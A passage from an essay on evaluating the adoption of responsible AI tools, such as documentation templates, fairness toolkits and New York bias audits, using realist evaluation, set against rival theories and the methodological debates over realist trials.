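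If resources are merely tight, Westhorp recommends asking fewer questions. In the invented company, an evaluator could collect edit histories from all 40 teams, which takes little work once someone has granted access, and interview people only in the eight teams that can help tell the theories apart. Someone with experience of the method could advise evaluators who have none. But Berman and colleagues doubt that individual researchers have the capacity or the incentive to study several companies over several years, and point to the World Bank's funds for evaluating development projects as a possible model.

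The tool may change before such a study is finished, because many responsible AI tools are software that developers update continually. The teams using them change their working methods too. Berman and colleagues observe that this is awkward for experiments, which assume that the intervention stays the same. It is somewhat less of a problem for a realist evaluation, because a theory about why people document data for their successors can still hold after the template changes. The evaluator still has to record which version each team had and when it changed. An update can even help test a theory if it reaches some teams before others and alters only the part of the tool that the theory depends on.

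Some changes would undermine the evidence. If, halfway through the study, the company let a language model draft the template's entries from the team's code and data, adoption might rise to 100% without any engineer having thought about the dataset. The entries would be detailed and punctual, so the evaluator could no longer tell from their content or timing why a team had written them. They would instead have to check whether people corrected mistakes in the drafts, added things the model could not have known, or approved the whole document in 20 seconds.

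## What the cases share, where they differ and which explanation fits them best

In realist terms, the five cases compare as follows.

| Case | Context | Candidate mechanism | Outcome | Observed or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness checklists and toolkits in technology companies | Staff have little time or training, and nobody questions their results | A toolkit's ready-made measures make the matter feel settled | People call a model fair on weak grounds | Researchers watched people make these choices on set tasks, but inferred the effect of time pressure |
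| Templates and stories about harm at a technology organisation | Clients set deadlines, and skipping a template has no consequences | Data scientists see no link between the template and their project, and a story can supply one | Data scientists skipped sections; outside volunteers who read the stories found more kinds of harm | Partly observed, because the volunteers thought aloud |
| Bias audits in New York City | Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies, and enforcement is weak | Employers think they are exempt, fear publishing a bad result or expect no penalty | Few posted audits and an unknown rate of compliance | Inferred, partly from auditors' accounts of their clients |
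| Assessments and ethics boards in public bodies | The people who raise concerns have little power over the system | Staff expect that nothing they write will change it | Documents and reports, with few known changes to systems | Inferred from published studies |
| Eclipse in general practices | A central team sends busy GPs alerts that name patients | A named patient makes the alert matter to the GP | GPs review the patient, according to participants | Inferred from interviews, chiefly with a doctor who helped to run the system |

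Nobody can see or measure a mechanism directly, as TASO's briefing points out, because it consists partly of what people think, but some studies get closer to it than others. The researchers who tested the stories and toolkits heard some of the participants' reasoning as they worked, whereas Gagua and colleagues had to reconstruct the reasoning of staff they had never met.

### Patterns and the cases that break them

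Lack of time comes up repeatedly. Product teams are short of time before a release, data scientists have clients waiting, and GPs have full surgeries. Eclipse is an exception, because in one practice the manager handled the system on the doctors' behalf, and patients still got their reviews.

Requirements often produce paperwork that changes no decisions. One team in the fieldwork by Nahar and colleagues filled in its templates afterwards to satisfy clients, and public bodies completed assessments that they then ignored. In New York, however, a legal requirement mostly failed to produce even visible paperwork. Organisations may not comply with a rule even symbolically unless someone checks.

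Knowledge seems to help people use a tool better. Experienced users of fairness toolkits were less likely to run every measure uncritically, and municipal staff in Finland struggled with explanations when they had no training. But Finland's AuroraAI ethics board had plenty of expertise and little apparent influence. Whether using a tool changes the AI system also depends on who makes the decisions.

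None of the five cases provides good evidence that a tool made an AI system fairer or safer, and the Eclipse study did not measure whether prescribing became safer. The comparison is therefore about adoption and quality of use, and it is loose because the cases differ in tools, laws and countries all at once.

### Lists of adoption factors and maturity models

Research on new technology often ends with a list of factors that help or hinder adoption, such as leaders' support, staff skills, money and regulation. A maturity model arranges similar factors into levels, from improvised work by a few enthusiasts to procedures that the whole organisation follows, measures and improves. A manager can use either to score a department in an afternoon, without guessing what anyone thinks, and see from the low scores what might need fixing. If a short list could predict which teams would use a template,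 paying to interview them about their reasoning would be hard to justify.

This approach works well for the English hospital trusts where old laboratory systems delayed digital pathology. "Compatible systems" is an item on its list, and the reason it matters is clear without a theory of pathologists' reasoning.

It is a weaker explanation for the organisation that Nahar and colleagues studied, which had templates, training and attentive governance staff, and might well have scored respectably on a maturity assessment. A defender could fairly reply that a better list would include incentives, which were missing. But the list would then have to specify that missing incentives can cancel the benefit of training, which would make it a small theory of how the factors work together.

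The same factor can also help in one setting and do harm in another. *Realist randomised controlled trials* (Bonell and colleagues, 2012) discusses programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy through mentoring, extra teaching and group activities. These programmes worked in New York City but not everywhere in the United States, and one in England may have increased pregnancies. The English programme often replaced ordinary schooling instead of adding to it. It also selected individuals judged to be at risk, who may have felt labelled or learned bad habits from each other. A list that counted mentoring as a strength would have been misleading in England.

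Evaluators could compare the two approaches by scoring a new set of teams on the list before introducing a tool, then predicting which teams would still be using it a year later. If adding the teams' stated reasons did not improve the predictions, the list alone would be the better choice.

### Adopting a practice for the sake of legitimacy

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many practices because society regards them as proper. A firm with the expected departments and procedures looks legitimate, which helps it attract support and survive, whether or not the procedures improve its work. Since the procedures may interfere with the work, the firm keeps the two apart, which sociologists call decoupling. It avoids close inspection and relies on everyone's good faith. This can happen even when managers sincerely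 believe in the procedures.

This theory closely fits the team that completed its templates for clients and the regulated firms that made fairness testing compulsory without hiring anyone who knew how to do it. It may also explain why organisations have produced hundreds of responsible AI tools but tested so few of them, a pattern that a study of one tool could easily miss. If having a tool is enough to earn approval, testing it brings little benefit and some risk.

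New York is harder to explain. Most of the employers in the searches posted no audit, and some paid for one but kept it private. On a simple reading of Meyer and Rowan, they should have posted audits to appear compliant and carried on hiring as before.

An institutional theorist could answer that an employer loses no legitimacy by leaving its page empty when its competitors' pages are empty too, whereas a bad result would embarrass it. This is plausible, but it makes the prediction depend on what other employers do and who is watching. The order of events could help to test it. If audits spread through an industry after a few admired companies posted theirs, with no change in enforcement, that would support the theory. If audits appeared only after the city's first large fine, fear of punishment would be the simpler explanation.

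### Treating ethics as technical work

In *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2023), Richmond Wong, Michael Madaio and Nick Merrill examined 27 AI ethics toolkits. They argue that the toolkits tend to present ethics as technical work for individual practitioners, and give little guidance on dealing with managers, colleagues and unequal power. On this view, better instructions or a clearer interface will not solve the problem, because an engineer who finds that a model is unfair may have no say over its release. A toolkit may even make things worse by making people responsible for problems they lack the authority to fix.

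The interviews by Balayn and colleagues support this argument, because many participants did not have the power to decide whether their own models were put into use. This evidence is not fully independent, however, because Madaio also co-wrote both checklist studies and the review by Berman and colleagues.

AuroraAI's broadly based ethics board did not treat ethics as purely technical, yet it met too late to change much. Lack of power therefore seems to matter even without the technical framing. Google's guidebook also complicates the argument, because it gave junior designers a little authority with data scientists.

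A company could test how much power matters by giving many teams the same toolkit but letting only some of them postpone a launch. If those teams changed their models no more often than the others, the result would cast serious doubt on the explanation.

### Whether a framework that absorbs its rivals can be wrong

No rival explanation fits every case. The argument about power best explains what happened to AuroraAI's board, and institutional theory best explains the templates completed for clients. In New York, weak enforcement and a loose definition explain at least as much as the pursuit of legitimacy.

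A realist can restate all of these explanations as configurations. The factors on a list become possible contexts, and the right to delay a launch becomes another. Institutional theory supplies a mechanism, the wish to look responsible, which operates where outsiders can see the procedures but not the work. Realist evaluation therefore gives evaluators a way to ask where each theory applies, rather than competing with the theories as they compete with each other.

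The framework's ability to accommodate every rival explanation is also a weakness, because if any result can be written as a configuration, no result counts against it. Some individual configurations have failed, though. Tilley, for example, judged that natural surveillance could not explain the fall in car crime in Hull.

A prediction also failed in the INCLUSIVE trial, which tested an anti-bullying programme called Learning Together in English secondary schools. *Are realist randomised controlled trials possible?* (Warren, Melendez-Torres and Bonell, 2022) reports that the researchers had expected the programme to help poorer pupils most. Because school culture can be particularly alienating for these pupils, they seemed to have the most to gain from a programme that increased their commitment to school. The programme reduced bullying, but the researchers found no difference in its effects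 by social background and acknowledged that their hypothesis was wrong.

A realist could have tried to defend the theory. While the trial was still under way, Bonell, Warren and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Realist trials and the testing of context-mechanism-outcome configurations* that a null result would not immediately show that a mechanism doesn't exist. Schools might not have carried out the programme properly, or another mechanism might have counteracted it. Both are possible, but an evaluator who can always appeal to them can never be shown to be wrong. Either explanation is reasonable only if separate evidence supports it, such as records showing that the meetings never took place.

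The framework assumes that a responsible AI tool's results vary with context by more than chance, and that knowing how people reason helps to predict or change those results. Either assumption could turn out to be false. If job titles and budgets predicted use as well as people's reasoning did, and remedies aimed at that reasoning worked no better than others, realist evaluation would be a more complicated way of describing what simpler methods had already found.

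### Context and mechanism are hard to separate

In *Realist evaluation: An immanent critique* (2015), Sam Porter, a nursing scholar who has carried out realist evaluations, blames researchers' difficulties with these terms at least partly on contradictions in the model. For example, Porter finds that Pawson and Tilley sometimes treat context as passive circumstances and sometimes as having causal powers.

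Even specialists get the terms wrong. In *The three stages of building and testing mid-level theories in a realist RCT* (2015), the INCLUSIVE researchers wrote that programmes work by "introducing *mechanisms*". Warren and colleagues later corrected this, because a programme introduces resources, and the mechanism depends on how people respond. In *Can "realist" randomised controlled trials be genuinely realist?* (2016), Van Belle, Wong and colleagues found that the mechanisms the INCLUSIVE researchers listed were all activities except one, the increased commitment of disengaged students.

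Realists can reply that the distinction depends on the question. A launch review is part of the context for someone evaluating a documentation template, but it is the programme for someone evaluating the review. If evaluators state what they are evaluating, they can usually say what was there before and how people responded to the new resource. The formula by Dalkin and colleagues helps with this.

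The reply is partly convincing, but it needs testing with evaluators who did not devise the terms. Two such teams could independently analyse the same interviews. If they chose different labels but predicted the same behaviour and recommended the same remedies, the confusion would be mostly about vocabulary. If their remedies differed because one team called a lack of trust "context" and the other called it "mechanism", the critics would be right that the problem affects practice. The coding difficulties in the synthesis by Gagua and colleagues give some reason to expect problems.

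### Explanations fitted after the fact

Evaluators can easily fit a configuration to results they already know, and retroduction seems to invite this.

Pawson's defence begins by accepting that explanations are guesses. A 2013 LSE blog review of his book *The Science of Evaluation* traces this view to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that we can only guess at the truth, and the psychologist Donald Campbell, who held that science becomes trustworthy through organised distrust. It doesn't matter where a guess came from if other people try hard to refute it.

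Retroduction also requires comparing explanations. *The contributions of scientific realism and critical realism to realist evaluation* (2023) explains that an evaluator should keep a proposed mechanism only if it accounts for the evidence better than competing explanations do. This is sound advice, but the best explanation of those compared can still be poor, and the evaluator usually chooses the competitors.

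This defence works only if researchers question each other's explanations, but in the five cases they seldom tested a configuration that another team had proposed. INCLUSIVE shows why such tests matter. Staff and students gave coherent accounts of how the programme had reduced bullying in their schools, but some of the mechanisms they considered most important turned out to have an average effect or none. A realist evaluation based only on interviews, as many are, would probably have reported those mechanisms as findings.

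Evaluators could answer the objection about hindsight by registering their configurations and then using them to predict what will happen in organisations they have not yet studied. If these predictions were clearly better than those of experienced managers who had never heard of realist evaluation, the objection would be much weaker. If they were no better, the explanations would probably reflect the evaluators' ingenuity more than what happens in the organisations.

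### Porter's attack and Pawson's answer

The British philosopher Roy Bhaskar developed critical realism. Its followers agree that unseen mechanisms cause events with Pawson and Tilley, who named Bhaskar among their influences. But in *The Science of Evaluation* Pawson dismissed critical realism as having "no use whatsoever" in applied research. In *The uncritical realism of realist evaluation*, Porter (2015) replied that Pawson had misread Bhaskar and that critical realism was better on two points.

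One concerns the difference between people's circumstances and their choices. Porter thinks that a mechanism combining resources with reasoning hides people's capacity to choose, and proposes another formula:

contextual mechanisms + programme mechanisms + agency = outcome

Agency here means people's ability to interpret their situation and decide what to do. *The possibility of critical realist randomised controlled trials* (Porter, McConnell and Reid, 2017) illustrates this with a British programme for the care of dying patients. When funding for staff training ended, nurses tended to keep promoting the programme by teaching each other informally, while doctors, facing the same change, were less committed to keeping it going.

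Pawson replied in 2016 in *Realist evaluation caricatured*. According to Porter's *Evaluating Realist Evaluation*, Pawson called the new formula potentially valuable but objected that realist evaluation already gives contexts causal powers. Pawson also warned that formulas encourage mechanical thinking, and Porter agreed. The two sides are close in practice, since anyone who uses the formula by Dalkin and colleagues already records resources and reasoning separately. Porter's extra term would be useful only if evaluators who used it noticed choices that others missed, such as those that distinguished the nurses from the doctors.

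The disagreement about values is more fundamental. Porter worries that evaluators adopt policymakers' judgements about what counts as "poor performance" and then look for efficient ways to correct it. They may overlook harm to the people concerned, as Porter admits having done. Porter wants evaluators to ask whether participants experience a programme as meeting their needs, including autonomy, and to praise or condemn it accordingly.

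Pawson thinks researchers should aspire to objectivity and opposes approaches in which they decide in advance how the world ought to be. He gives the example of a job creation scheme that counts as a success if it recruits many unemployed people and as a failure if the jobs are mostly short-term and part-time. Pawson also cites a review of Megan's Law, under which American authorities tell the public about convicted sex offenders. The law's unintended consequences varied from place to place, and people disagreed about its merits. Porter, who is not a neutral reporter of Pawson's views, replies that evaluators who describe such disagreements are still responsible for their own values.

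Under New York's law, for example, an employer can comply by publishing a very poor result. A realist evaluator could explain why the employer did so without asking whether the city should accept such a result. The method allows that question but doesn't require it, so Porter's argument has some merit.

Researchers could check how serious the problem is by interviewing people affected by programmes that realists have already evaluated. If these people readily described harms that the evaluations had missed, Porter's criticism would be justified. If the evaluators had usually recorded the harms as unintended outcomes, Pawson's approach would look adequate.

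### Whether a randomised trial can be realist

Nahar and colleagues randomly assigned people to read different stories, which raises the question of whether a realist can learn from such an experiment. Pawson and Tilley had criticised trials for ignoring context. In 2012, Bonell and colleagues accepted that many trials ignore context, but argued that realists need trials.

Bonell and colleagues wrote that without a control group, a realist can show that an explanation is plausible but not that it is probable. If HIV infections fall in South African villages that received small loans and health education, the reason may be that the loans kept girls in school. But the organisers may have chosen the villages most determined to tackle HIV, or villages where infections were unusually high and would have fallen anyway. Bonell and colleagues also noticed that Pawson and Tilley's own examples, such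 as the Canadian prison study, often include a comparison group.

In *Realist RCTs of complex interventions; an oxymoron*, Marchal, Westhorp and colleagues (2013), including Pawson, rejected the proposal for realist RCTs. They argued that trials rest on positivism, broadly the view that science should deal only with what we can observe, and suggested the name "theory informed RCT" instead. Van Belle and colleagues added that researchers who turn mechanisms into variables lose sight of how context and reasoning combine, and that a trial can test only a few simple configurations.

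Bonell and colleagues replied in 2016 that random assignment is just a practical way to make groups comparable. Some American charter schools with too many applicants choose pupils by lottery. They asked whether a realist studying these schools would have to ignore the lottery and find a worse comparison.

Porter, McConnell and Reid took a third position. They agreed that trials don't fit Pawson and Tilley's idea of a mechanism, but thought trials could fit critical realism, which separates a programme's resources from people's responses. A trial would measure outcomes, while other research would examine the context and people's experiences.

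The argument was largely theoretical until the INCLUSIVE results appeared. When the researchers analysed all the schools together, they found no evidence that their proposed mechanisms explained the fall in bullying. They then used interviews to develop more specific theories. One was that the programme gives pupils a stronger sense of belonging, but only in schools with the capacity to involve them closely. In schools with good leadership, little bullying at the start and an inclusive culture, a greater sense of belonging helped explain the later fall in bullying. Bullying also fell in other schools, but belonging did not explain it there.

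Realists look for this kind of result, which an average across all the schools would have hidden. It also counts against the claim that realist trials are a contradiction in terms. Van Belle and colleagues themselves accept numbers as "indicators" of a mechanism, and a questionnaire about belonging can provide one.

The result is still tentative because many of the analyses were exploratory and unplanned, and the questionnaires did not cover every mechanism. Warren and colleagues suggest that pupils in the more troubled schools learned to resolve conflicts, but this explanation is less secure than the one about belonging. The researchers assigned schools to the programme at random but could not do the same with good leadership or a sense of belonging, so well-led schools may differ from others in ways that nobody measured.

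Few researchers have followed their example. Bonell, Melendez-Torres and Warren (2024) have since defended realist trials in a book, but *A Comparison of Methods for Testing and Implementing Community Health Interventions in Childhood* (2025) identified only one that anyone had carried out. A second trial of a similar programme, with the theory about belonging registered in advance, would be the best test. Supporters of realist trials would have a strong case if belonging again explained the fall in bullying only in well-led schools. But if each new trial required new contexts and mechanisms to fit its results, Van Belle and colleagues would have good reason to say that trials can't capture how programmes work.

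The same approach could help explain why data scientists ignore templates. Bonell and colleagues recommended factorial trials, which test two measures separately and together. Several companies could randomly assign their AI teams to four groups. The first would receive stories about harms its own projects could cause, the second would get two days free of client work to complete the template, the third would get both, and the fourth would get neither.

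Comparing the groups would help show whether disbelief or lack of time is the main obstacle, or whether people need both a reason to care and the time to act on it. This design would also overcome one limitation of the school trial, because the researchers would assign part of the context at random. They would still need to interview the teams, since some might spend the two days catching up on other work.
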